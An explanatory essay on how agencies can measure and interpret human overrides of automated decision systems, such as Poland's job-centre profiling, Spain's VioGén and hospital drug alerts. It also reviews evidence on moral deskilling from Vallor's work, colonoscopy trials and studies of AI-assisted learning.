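Organisations often record less than this. In *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article in the human resources trade publication People Managing People, an enterprise architect says that when someone overrides a system, companies usually record the final outcome but not always the disagreement, and nobody can calculate an override rate from records that leave it out.

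The log must include agreements as well as overrides. The system's undetected errors are all in cases where the official agreed with it, so an agency that logs only overrides cannot find them.

An official who agrees with the program may have reached the same conclusion independently, or she may have written "grant", seen the program's "refuse" and changed her mind. The agency can tell these cases apart only if the log includes her first view. It can then count how often people give up their own view for the program's, and how often they are right to. An official who changes her mind isn't always showing automation bias, since the program may have found a bank account that she missed.

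Time records are a crude measure, but they can show that real judgement was impossible. At the Polish job centres that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, counsellors had to complete 16 of the 24 questions during an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures that put the average interview in December 2014 at 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Managers should not respond by setting a minimum time, because staff can meet it by leaving a file open without working on it.

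An official who grants half the payment has partly overridden a refusal, so the log should record the amount granted as well as a yes or no. It should also keep earlier versions of the data she entered, since she can change the system's output by changing an answer.

### What a rate alone can hide

The Polish counsellors changed the automatic profile in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures from 2015, but 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile. Both figures describe the same behaviour, although the first might suggest that hardly anyone dared to disagree and the second that half the workforce did.

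Heavy workloads and wary managers discouraged overrides, so the low rate does not show confidence in the program. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. Counsellors had to type a justification for every change, and the software warned them that it recorded each one.

The rate also missed some of the discretion that counsellors used. The program listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for applicants whose main problem was having no address. An agency that counted only formal overrides would have missed this practice. Another approach was to make sure that homeless people, whatever their score, ended up in the third profile, which offered almost no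 help.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool used. The government withdrew the tool in 2019.

Spain's VioGén system scores the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again, and the police base her protection on the score. People often cite a 95% agreement rate between officers and the system. The EDPS presents this figure as a finding of Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), but the auditors had no access to the system's data and took it from a 2014 study. The audit also describes the figure both as the share of scores that officers left unchanged and as the share of officers who did not change the score. The Polish figures show how much these two shares can differ.

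AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* adds that officers could manually raise the score if they saw a higher risk. If they could not also lower it, the override rate leaves out every case in which an officer thought the score was too high. The interior ministry has since revised the questionnaire behind the score and introduced a successor, VioGén 2, in early 2025, so a rate from 2014 is poor evidence of what Spanish police do now.

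Hospital drug alerts, which warn a doctor that a prescription may clash with an allergy or another medicine, have the opposite pattern. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. A high override rate can be consistent with good judgment, because a program that warns about every conceivable interaction produces many alerts that a competent doctor should ignore.

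The rates also have different denominators. If a program checks 10,000 prescriptions and warns about 500, and doctors override 450 of the warnings, the override rate is 90% of warnings but 4.5% of all prescriptions. The Polish rate is a share of all profiles, so it is more comparable to the second figure.

Hospitals still use these alerts, and many have since removed the least useful ones or sorted them by severity. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. Only one sorted its alerts by severity, and its software did not let doctors proceed with a prescription that had triggered a most severe alert. Doctors there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital. Blocking these prescriptions may well have protected patients, but the 100% rate doesn't measure doctors' judgement because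 they could not override the alerts.

A study of the Polish system, *How Context Matters*, groups the factors that affect how staff oversee such tools into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An agency that compares two offices' override rates should first check that the offices have similar rules, workloads, training and software. Even if they do, the agency can't tell from the rates alone which office is doing better.

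### Override precision and catch rate

To find out, the agency needs two other measures:

override precision = right overrides ÷ all overrides

catch rate = system errors that people override correctly ÷ all system errors

Suppose two offices each use the program to handle 1,000 heating applications. Every application has a right answer, grant or refuse, and the program gets 50 wrong in each office. Each office overrides it 60 times.

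| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Right overrides | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong overrides | 15 | 45 |
| Override precision | 75% | 25% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| System errors left uncorrected | 5 | 35 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 20 | 80 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, and each would have made 50 errors if its staff had accepted every recommendation. By overriding, Office A's officials removed 30 of those errors, while Office B's officials added 30 more.

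Neither precision nor catch rate is enough by itself. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an office that overrides only the five most glaring errors has a precision of 100%, but it catches only 10% of the errors and leaves 45 in place. Reversing all 1,000 recommendations would raise the catch rate to 100%, but it would also turn 950 correct recommendations into wrong decisions.

When the two kinds of mistake do equal harm, overriding reduces total harm only if precision is above 50%. That threshold changes if one kind is worse. Office B corrects 15 errors but makes 45 wrong overrides, so its overrides reduce total harm if an uncorrected error does more than three times as much harm as a wrong override. This could be the case if most uncorrected errors leave a family without heating and most wrong overrides cost the agency €200. The agency should therefore calculate both measures separately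 for recommendations to grant and recommendations to refuse.

The calculation is also more complicated when there are more than two options. A Polish counsellor could have moved someone wrongly assigned to the third profile into the first, which was equally wrong. That override would not have corrected the error, so it should not count towards the office's catch rate.

### Sensitivity and caution

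Office B might do badly because its staff cannot recognise the program's errors, or because they are too quick or too slow to act on their doubts. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by measuring sensitivity and caution separately. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes cases where the system is wrong from cases where it is right. Caution is how much evidence they want before they override.

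Let H be the catch rate and F the share of the system's right outputs that people override. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

caution = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

In Office A, H is 90% and F is 15 out of 950, or 1.6%. In Office B they are 30% and 4.7%.

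| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3.43 | 1.15 |
| Caution | 0.43 | 1.10 |

A manager who looked only at Office B's catch rate might tell the staff to override more often. If the staff became less cautious but no better at spotting errors, and caught 50% of the errors instead of 30%, they would also override about 119 correct recommendations. The office's total errors would rise from 80 to about 144.

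Staff need better files, more time or training to improve at spotting errors. Their caution about overriding depends more on their instructions and on what happens to them after an override. A penalty for every override, like the one naviHealth's targets created, makes people more cautious without making them worse at spotting errors.

How cautious officials should be about overriding also depends on how often the system fails. If it errs in 5% of cases, and wrongly overriding does as much harm as wrongly deferring, an official should override only when the evidence in the file is at least 19 times as likely if the system is wrong as if it is right. Under this rule, officials in Office B would almost never override, because their sensitivity is low.

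These formulas assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, and they do not work when an office catches every error or none. They are best used as a rough guide to which remedy to try.

### Establishing who was right

All of this depends on knowing which overrides were right. The most obvious way to find out is to wait for the outcome, which sometimes works. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whose risk the VioGén algorithm scored as low in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the score and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

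Had an officer raised the score, the police might have protected her and she might have lived. The log would then have shown an override followed by no attack. It would have shown exactly the same if the officer had been wrong and no attack had been coming. People see the result of the decision they made and seldom learn what the other decision would have led to. (The same article credits VioGén with reducing repeat attacks overall, so nobody should assume that officers would do better by ignoring it.)

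The heating program has the same problem. If an official grants a payment, a later check can show whether the applicant told the truth, but the agency has no reason to check after a refusal, even though the family may be left without heat.

An agency can fill part of this gap if it assigns applications to officials at random. Suppose a lenient official grants 900 out of 1,000 applications, and later checks find 45 false claims among those granted. A strict colleague grants 800 out of 1,000, with 32 false claims. The lenient official's extra 100 grants included 13 more false claims, so about 87 of the 100 people whom only the strict official would have refused were probably entitled to the money. The calculation assumes that the lenient official would also have granted everything her colleague did, which the agency would have to test by giving both officials some of the same files.

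Outcomes are also a poor way to judge one person's decision. An official may reasonably accept a convincing forged invoice. Her agency should count the case as an error when it measures the process, but it should not conclude that she was careless.

#### Blind second review

The second method is to have an experienced colleague decide the case again from the file. She should not see the program's output or the first official's decision. Her cases should include both overrides and agreements, so that she can't guess what the first official did.

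A single reviewer is not enough when errors are rare. Office A accepted 940 recommendations, of which only five were wrong. A reviewer who makes a mistake in 5% of files would report about 52 errors, nearly all of them her own mistakes. The office's catch rate would appear to be 47% instead of 90%. If a second, equally reliable reviewer independently decides the 52 disputed files and the agency counts only the errors both reviewers find, about seven remain. This works less well when the file is misleading, since both reviewers may make the same mistake.

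Most agencies can review only a sample of accepted recommendations. If Office B reviewed one in ten, it would expect to find three or four errors, enough to signal a problem. The same sample in Office A would probably contain none, so that office would have to combine several months of samples to estimate its catch rate.

The EDPS advises agencies to make samples representative of different groups and to look harder at high-risk cases and those where the system's confidence is low. If an agency reviews some cases at twice the rate of others, it must give each case from the more heavily sampled group half the weight in its estimate. The EDPS also points out that sampling usually happens after the decision, so it may reveal harm only once someone has suffered it. The agency should therefore reopen any wrong decision it finds and look for others like it.

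#### Review of the reasons

Reading only the stated reasons is quicker. A reviewer asks whether the reason is true, whether the rules allow it and whether it supports the decision. This can expose bad overrides that happened to turn out well. Training material told Polish counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between an unemployed person's attitude and her answers. A reviewer should ask what the counsellor saw that justified the change.

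Reasons are also useful for finding faults in the program. If 30 officials in one month write that the income data were out of date, the agency should fix the data. But people can write a good reason for a bad decision, or think of one afterwards, and an official who writes well will look better than an equally good colleague who just writes "boiler broken". Reviewing reasons should therefore supplement blind review rather than replace it.

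#### Seeded cases

Airports use a more direct method, Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. It inserts realistic but fictional images of dangerous items into X-ray pictures of real luggage at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted them. Attention tends to fade because real threats are rare, and the test images both measure and counteract this.

A benefits agency could place invented applications among the real ones. In 40 of them, the program's recommendation would be clearly wrong, perhaps because it had confused two people with the same name. If the staff correct 28, their catch rate is 70%. The agency also needs invented applications in which the program is right, because otherwise an official who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

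The proportion of seeded errors has to stay low. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searched pictures for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If an agency seeds many wrong recommendations, its staff will therefore be more alert than they are on an ordinary day.

Invented applicants also create practical problems. A conscientious official will call them, so somebody has to answer, and the system must not send them any money. The agency should tell staff beforehand that it uses seeded cases, but not which ones, and should count time spent on them as work. The results still apply only to the kinds of error the agency thought to plant.

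### When the right answer is itself in dispute

These methods assume that a right answer exists and that somebody can find it. That is reasonable when the program has confused two people, but less so when an applicant has spent his heating money on his brother's funeral. One official thinks nobody should have to choose between heating and a funeral. Another thinks helping him would be unfair to families who went without things to save for the winter. Both know all the facts, and no later event will show which of them was right.

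A panel can vote on such a case, but the vote only shows what most reviewers believe. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller grants would easily have passed a blind review by their colleagues. Seeded cases do not help either, because whoever writes the answer key has to take a side. If the agency reports the catch rate, it presents that person's moral view as a measurement.

Counting contested cases separately is more honest. Suppose reviewers find that 40 of an office's 60 overrides were right and eight were wrong, and they cannot agree about the other 12 even after discussing them. The office should report a precision of 83% for the 48 settled cases and state that 12 were in dispute. If it counted the disputed cases as failures, precision would fall to 67%, and officials would learn to avoid the cases where their discretion matters most.

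In a contested case, a reviewer can still check whether the official knew the relevant facts, considered the applicant's explanation and treated similar applicants alike. The agency can also check whether disputed overrides favour one group of applicants. An override log cannot replace tests of moral skill, which assess whether an official notices and weighs what matters morally. If the same dispute keeps coming up, those responsible for the rules should either settle it openly or accept that officials may reasonably differ.

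### How measurement can suppress overrides

People may override less when they know someone is counting their overrides, whether or not overriding is right. A well-known example from outside computing is that of American judges, who sentence under federal guidelines that give a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record. Until 2005 the guidelines were binding, but a judge could depart from the range in unusual cases, much as an official can override a score.

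In April 2003 Congress passed the Feeney Amendment, whose supporters thought judges were sentencing below the federal guidelines too often. Courts had to send the Sentencing Commission the documents on each sentence, including the judge's written reasons, and congressional committees could ask for them. The Justice Department had to either report individual downward departures to Congress, with the judge's name, or adopt a stricter policy for opposing and appealing them. It chose the stricter policy and told prosecutors to report many such departures to headquarters. Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that collecting information on individual judges could look like an attempt to intimidate them.

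The share of sentences within the guideline range rose from 65% in fiscal year 2002 to about 72% in 2004. In January 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, and the share fell to about 62%. The reporting cannot explain the whole rise, because the amendment also restricted the permitted grounds for departure and told appeal courts to review departures afresh. The figures also don't show whether the departures that judges stopped making would have been justified, and Congress hadn't asked for the data needed to find out.

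TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on a survey that deals more directly with monitoring by software. Black Book Research surveyed 202 American nurses in August 2026.

| Nurses' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Others can trace individual activities to a nurse | 71% |
| Changed the timing of records or the order of care to avoid negative flags | 52% |
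| Managers use AI-derived data for performance reviews or coaching | 51% |
| Use workarounds to reduce alerts | 49% |
| Feel safe overriding the AI | 38% |
| Less willing to report a near miss | 33% |

The survey is small, commercial and based on self-reports. It covers many kinds of AI, from staffing programs to note-taking, so it cannot show that override logs in particular make nurses afraid. The answers about records and near misses are still worrying for anyone who plans to measure overrides, because a hospital's figures could improve while its care got worse. If half the staff alter the timing of their notes, the log's time entries become unreliable, and if a third report fewer near misses, the hospital loses one way of discovering that the system was wrong.

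### Safeguards for the people measured

The simplest safeguard is to report results for groups. An agency loses little information this way, because figures for individuals are mostly noise. If the program is wrong in 5% of cases, an official who handles 100 applications a year sees about five errors. If she catches three, her catch rate is 60%, and one more would make it 80%. A group of 20 such officials sees about 100 errors, so one more catch changes the group's rate by only one percentage point.

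The agency should set a minimum group size, perhaps ten people, and avoid publishing results for overlapping groups that would let someone work out one person's figures. It should still compare results across groups of applicants. If officials correct the program's errors twice as often for Dutch-born applicants as for others, the agency needs to know, even though the report names nobody.

Group figures may not reveal an official who grants payments to her friends. An agency should handle such cases through complaints and specific investigations, in which the investigator opens only the relevant files and tells the official why, unless a warning would let her destroy evidence. Searching everyone's overrides for suspicious patterns would catch a few more offenders, but other officials would learn that it is safer to agree with the system.

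The people measuring overrides should work outside the management chain that decides on promotion and discipline. Managers should receive the group report but not be able to look up names. This goes further than the data clauses of S. 2997, which restrict only sharing. Managers should also have no target for the override rate, even a well-meant one. If every team must override 5% of recommendations, a team at 3% in the last week of the month will reject some just to meet the target.

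Staff should be able to see their own entries, correct them and add context. In the nurses' survey, 56% said managers treat AI output as objective although it lacks context, and 59% said individual measures leave out teamwork. A nurse whose log shows a 40-minute delay should be able to record that she was helping a colleague with a cardiac arrest. She should also get her results on seeded cases privately, as airport screeners do, because she can learn from a missed error without her supervisor hearing about it.

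A nurse who believes that her hospital punished her for an override needs access to her own record and to anonymous figures showing how often her colleagues made the same choice. Her union or staff committee should receive the group reports at the same time as management, and should have a say in what the log collects before logging begins. Everyone in the log should be able to see who has opened their entries.

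## Moral deskilling: the claim and the evidence

An override log can show that officials seldom correct a program's errors, but not why. They may be afraid or short of time, or they may no longer notice that anything is wrong. Moral deskilling refers to that last possibility, and also to people who never acquire the skill. The idea comes mainly from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and so far people have argued about it much more than they have measured it.

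### Vallor's argument

Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, adapts a concept from the sociology of work. Sociologists speak of deskilling when, for example, factories buy automatic machine tools and no longer need much of what their machinists know. Vallor argues that people can lose moral skill in a similar way:

1. People acquire moral skill through practice. They need many occasions to judge real situations, good examples to follow, and feedback.
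2. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it, depends on moral skill.
3. New technology changes what people do, and can remove the occasions for practice or the feedback.
4. People who no longer get the practice may lose their moral skill or never develop it, and then they cannot develop practical wisdom either.

Suppose a trainee caseworker wants to refuse a hardship waiver to a man who missed three appointments. A senior colleague points out that his letter mentions a daughter in hospital. After a few dozen conversations like this, the trainee notices such details herself. If a program sorts the applications and she only confirms its results, these conversations stop.

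In Vallor's account, moral skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. An official may see that a family will lose its home and still refuse the waiver because she wants to leave on time. A virtuous official uses her skill reliably, and does so because she cares about the outcome.

The third step depends on the facts of each case. In an earlier paper, *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013), she says that whether a given technology deskills anyone is an empirical question, and notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. Her argument therefore gives a reason to look for moral deskilling in a benefits office or a hospital, but doesn't show that it has happened there.

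Vallor argues that the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines decided well. She compares moral skill with craftsmanship. Many people would regret it if nobody could make a beautiful chair any longer, even if factories made equally good ones, and she thinks the loss of moral skill would be far worse. She also argues that people who supervise a decision have no basis for overruling it unless they have experience of making decisions of the same or a similar kind.

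The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan by the philosopher Seth Lazar and colleagues, adds that people learn from simple cases how to handle hard ones. Having a computer settle the standard cases and pass the unusual ones to a person is otherwise sensible, but it means trainees have to start with the unusual ones. The plan also warns about systems that give verdicts without reasons. If a computer replaced a high court and only announced who had won, lawyers would learn to predict its rulings and stop thinking about what justified them. Language models have weakened this point because they readily supply reasons, but a lawyer who reads a finished argument still gets less practice than one who has to construct it.

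### Weapons, new media and care robots

Vallor's 2015 paper applies the argument to three technologies. The weapons case, which she had worked out at length two years earlier, is the closest to the problem of overrides. A soldier who decides whether to fire has to judge who is a threat and how much force is proportionate. If an autonomous weapon selects the target and a soldier can only veto it, the soldier needs a much narrower set of skills. The soldier may have a fraction of a second to decide and may be watching dozens or hundreds of machines at once.

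Vallor then asks how anyone becomes qualified to hold the veto. Suppose an algorithm defends a government's network but needs an officer's approval for each counter-attack. If algorithms have handled such attacks for years, the officer has never had to choose a proportionate response herself, or been corrected by someone more experienced when she chose badly. Ethics textbooks would not replace that experience, and Vallor doubts that simulators would, because nothing serious depends on their outcomes.

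New media put the skill of attention at risk. A person who follows several screens at once gets less practice at giving someone else their full attention, and may miss signs of distress. Ophir, Nass and Wagner found in 2009 that people who habitually used several media at once were more easily distracted by irrelevant information. But they compared people by their existing habits, so distractible people may simply use more screens.

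The third case concerns robots that look after sick or elderly people. A good carer has to know what a patient needs. She also has to know how to help him wash without humiliating him, which she learns by doing it. If robots do this work, nurses and relatives lose the chance to learn. Vallor would still accept machines that take over specific exhausting tasks, because carers could then give more of their energy to the patient.

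Technology can also raise moral skill, which Vallor calls moral upskilling. In the 2013 paper she suggests that a system could point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or show them how well their pattern of decisions fits their profession's standards. A benefits program could show a caseworker that she grants waivers twice as often to people who write fluent letters as to others in the same circumstances. Few officials get feedback like this. But Vallor thinks that market and cultural forces currently do little to encourage such uses, and an agency that buys software to save staff time is unlikely to ask for them.

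### Is the loss in the person or the institution?

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) accepts that deskilling is a danger but thinks Vallor is wrong about where it arises. He attributes to her the view that soldiers can learn military virtue only in war. If that were true, he argues, courage in battle would have nothing in common with courage elsewhere. Most modern soldiers would never acquire military virtue, because they see too little combat to form the habit. Civilians would also have no standing to judge what an army does, which would be a problem in a democracy.

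His main example is one that Vallor also uses. In March 1968, during the My Lai massacre, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between fleeing Vietnamese villagers and the American soldiers who were killing them. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a disciplined family that condemned the racism around it, and that he had been a scout and an active member of his church. He plausibly brought much of his moral skill with him to Vietnam. By the same reasoning, a decent person who supervises a machine might bring enough moral skill to the job.

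Hovd instead sees the danger in the institution. What a professional can do depends on her surroundings, as a basketball player's skill depends on the rules. When American college basketball banned dunking from 1967 to 1976, its best dunkers lost an advantage although nothing about them had changed. Armed drones similarly changed the surroundings of military decisions by making air strikes cheaper and politically easier, so the United States could carry out more of them. Each strike might look acceptable to the person who approves it, but nobody is well placed to ask how living under drones for years affects a population. Hovd therefore expects more deskilling among leaders than among operators.

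This fits much of what happened in automated administration. An Australian jobseeker's caseworker who has little scope to change a score has not become a worse person, and she could use her judgement again if the agency changed the rule. Hovd's argument against Vallor is less successful because it depends on a strong reading of her. In a passage he quotes from the 2015 paper, she says that only the actual context of war can teach such virtues, but in the 2013 paper she requires only experience with the same or similar decisions. On that weaker claim, a former scout who joins a benefits office may bring patience and fairness but still have to learn that a tenant who has stopped opening letters is often frightened rather than evasive.

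### Practising somewhere else

People who lose moral practice in one area may gain it in another. The Australian National University's plan suggests that a parent whose robot orders the groceries and cooks could spend more time with the children, which also takes moral skill. It adds that a society can keep its moral competence without people making every decision, provided enough of them still make some.

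In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor (2017) doubts that this will happen by itself. Earlier waves of automation eventually created new kinds of work in which people could develop expertise, but she argues that present technical, political and economic conditions may disrupt that pattern. When computers saved time at the Dutch student grants department, for example, it replaced the officials with form processors rather than having them spend longer talking with students. Skill may also transfer only so far, since becoming a more attentive father does not teach someone when a state should forgive a debt.

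Another objection is that people might learn moral judgement by study, without practice. The Australian plan treats this as a serious objection but predicts that the argument for deskilling will survive it, because a person has to be sensitive to what matters in a situation before she can reason about it, and she is unlikely to develop that sensitivity without relevant experience. The trainee caseworker could have passed an exam on the meaning of "undue hardship" and still have overlooked the sentence about the hospital.

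### Could artificial moral agents help?

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman make a broader version of Vallor's argument. Like Aristotle, they hold that exercising practical wisdom is part of living well. They therefore argue that people lose something if AI gradually takes over decisions about hiring, loans and allocating resources, even if every decision becomes fairer.

In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) replies that this argument assumes people will hand over their moral decisions. He considers artificial moral agents, systems that would choose their own ethical standards and act on them in new situations. Following Aristotle, he argues that an agent is responsible for an action only if it controls the action and knows what it is doing. A sufficiently advanced system might control its actions, but it would not meet the knowledge condition, because people grasp what matters morally partly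 through feelings such as fear, pity and shame, which he thinks the system would lack. Since the system could not bear responsibility, people could not pass their moral judgement on to it. They would have to keep deliberating, and could develop their practical wisdom by arguing with the system.

Yang's argument is weakest where it moves from "people should not defer" to "people will not defer". Staff in the robodebt scheme processed notices without a proper review, although no one thought the software could be held responsible for the debts. People remained responsible on paper, but that didn't make them deliberate. Yang's proposal is more convincing as a description of a good arrangement, in which an official has to work out her own view and a system challenges it. For that to happen, the agency has to give the official time and a reason to think.

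Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can responsibly use systems they don't fully understand, as long as they have well-developed character and judgement and know enough about what the systems do. This proposal has a similar gap because, if Vallor is right, long use of such systems could erode the judgement that makes their use safe.

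### How officials' outlook narrows without AI

Officials who work with AI should be compared with actual officials who work without it, not with an ideal official. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), Bernardo Zacka describes how ordinary frontline work can narrow people's moral outlook. He spent eight months as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency, and argues that officials have to balance using public money efficiently, treating clients fairly, responding to their particular needs and showing them respect. These demands conflict every day, and there is never enough time or money to satisfy them all.

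Many officials make this bearable by attending to only some of the demands:

| Outlook | What the official attends to | What she tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Processing cases quickly and correctly | That a client is confused or desperate |
| Enforcement | Catching people who abuse the programme | That most mistakes are honest |
| Caregiving | Helping the client in front of her | Fairness to everyone else in the queue |

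Officials can develop any of these outlooks without having a bad character or using a computer. Each outlook contains something a good official needs, but becomes a problem when it displaces the others. The Dutch officials who labelled parents as malicious fit the description of the enforcement outlook well. Zacka thinks officials can resist this narrowing by watching their own reactions and by discussing cases with colleagues who have the opposite tendency.

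This differs from moral deskilling as Vallor describes it, because Zacka's officials have plenty of occasions to judge, perhaps too many. If work pressure narrows their outlook, software that takes over the routine cases might widen it again, as long as the agency doesn't fill the time with more cases. But the software might also do harm by ending conversations between colleagues. So if staff have a narrow outlook after an agency introduces software, the agency can't assume the software caused it. It needs to know what their outlook was before, or to compare them with similar staff who work without the software.

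### Evidence from technical skills

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. The most closely related good measurements come from medicine, where researchers can count what doctors find with and without a machine's help.

The best-known study is a Polish one of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced software to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. It compared only examinations done without the software. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4%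 of 795 examinations. In the three months after, when the same doctors were using the software for some of their other patients, this adenoma detection rate was 22.4% across 648 examinations.

A fall of six percentage points matters because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may have changed between them. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those that used the software, and a heavier workload could also have made doctors less thorough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as a signal that calls for further research and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on AI in cancer screening, also advises caution.

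A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 examinations, they counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
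|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The inexperienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, nearly vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change).

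The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the 95% confidence interval of the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The Norwegian trial also had no control group. Inexperienced doctors normally improve with time, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill. In addition, three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

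The Norwegian figures also show how easily a change in the mix of patients can be mistaken for a change in doctors' skill. In the first two phases, doctors found polyps in 56% of patients who came for surveillance, mostly because of earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 of every 100 patients had bowel disease instead of coming for surveillance, the overall rate would fall by six percentage points even if the doctors' skill stayed the same. An agency that compares its caseworkers' decisions from one year to the next could make the same mistake if its applicants have changed.

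#### Skills that people never acquire

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) distinguishes the loss of a skill from the failure to acquire one. It describes an experiment in which students reviewed one another's work with prompts from an AI tool. When the researchers removed the tool, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. This shows that the students depended on the tool, but the study was too short to show a lasting effect.

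Randomised trials give better evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group did not finish significantly faster, and on a test afterwards without AI, they averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. Those who asked the assistant for explanations generally scored higher than those who let it write the code.

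Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without one, but did 17% worse in the exam, which everyone took without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. Their practice results improved even more, and in the exam they did about as well as pupils who had never had a chatbot. Design can apparently prevent much of the harm, which supports Vallor's view that the effect depends on how people use a technology.

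*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained in colonoscopy with AI performed better later, but the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

#### From polyps to hardship

All these studies measure technical skill, and none tests whether people notice, weigh or act on a moral consideration. They make it plausible that people can also lose a moral skill or fail to acquire one, since spotting the sentence about the hospital, like spotting a polyp, requires trained attention. Weighing that sentence against the rules and other people's claims is less similar to spotting a polyp.

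Moral decisions also often get less feedback than technical ones. A laboratory can tell a doctor whether she removed an adenoma, and a programmer's code runs or fails, but a caseworker who wrongly refuses a waiver may never hear of the family again. Moral skill could therefore fade faster than technical skill once practice stops, because so little corrects the decline. But it could also be that many officials had little chance to develop the skill in the first place, and so have less of it to lose.

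Financial work is somewhat closer to the judgement officials exercise. According to Buijsman and colleagues, auditors who mainly worked with decision-support systems were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Financial professionals also reported knowing less about their customers as they relied more on AI. The first finding compares groups that may have differed in other ways, and the second relies on self-reports.

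### Evidence on moral conduct

Some experiments deal with morality directly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues report 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and were paid more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine.

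| Who reported, and how | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine that followed the participant's explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine that the participant told how far to favour profit over accuracy | 12–16% |

People cheated most when they could get a machine to lie without explicitly telling it to. This finding is serious for any organisation whose managers set a program's goals, because a manager who would never tell a caseworker to refuse valid claims might tell a program to "maximise savings".

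The experiment does not show that the participants had lost moral skill. Researchers assigned them to these conditions at random, and a few minutes is too short a time to forget that reporting a two as a six is false. The task also requires little moral skill, since it involves nothing subtle to notice and no conflicting duties to weigh. The vague instruction let people profit while telling themselves they hadn't lied. Most of those who had to state the rule were honest, which suggests that the ability was intact and that the willingness depended on the situation.

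People's moral judgements also respond to what an AI tells them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compares three groups of about 40 people, who saw moral judgements from other people, from an AI, or from an AI that also gave reasons. Conformity did not differ significantly between the first and third groups, but both differed clearly from the group that saw AI judgements without reasons. The study concludes that an AI's reasons can sway people because it seems unbiased and ethically knowledgeable. But someone who changes her mind after hearing an argument may be using her moral skill well. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test her later on cases without an AI's opinion.

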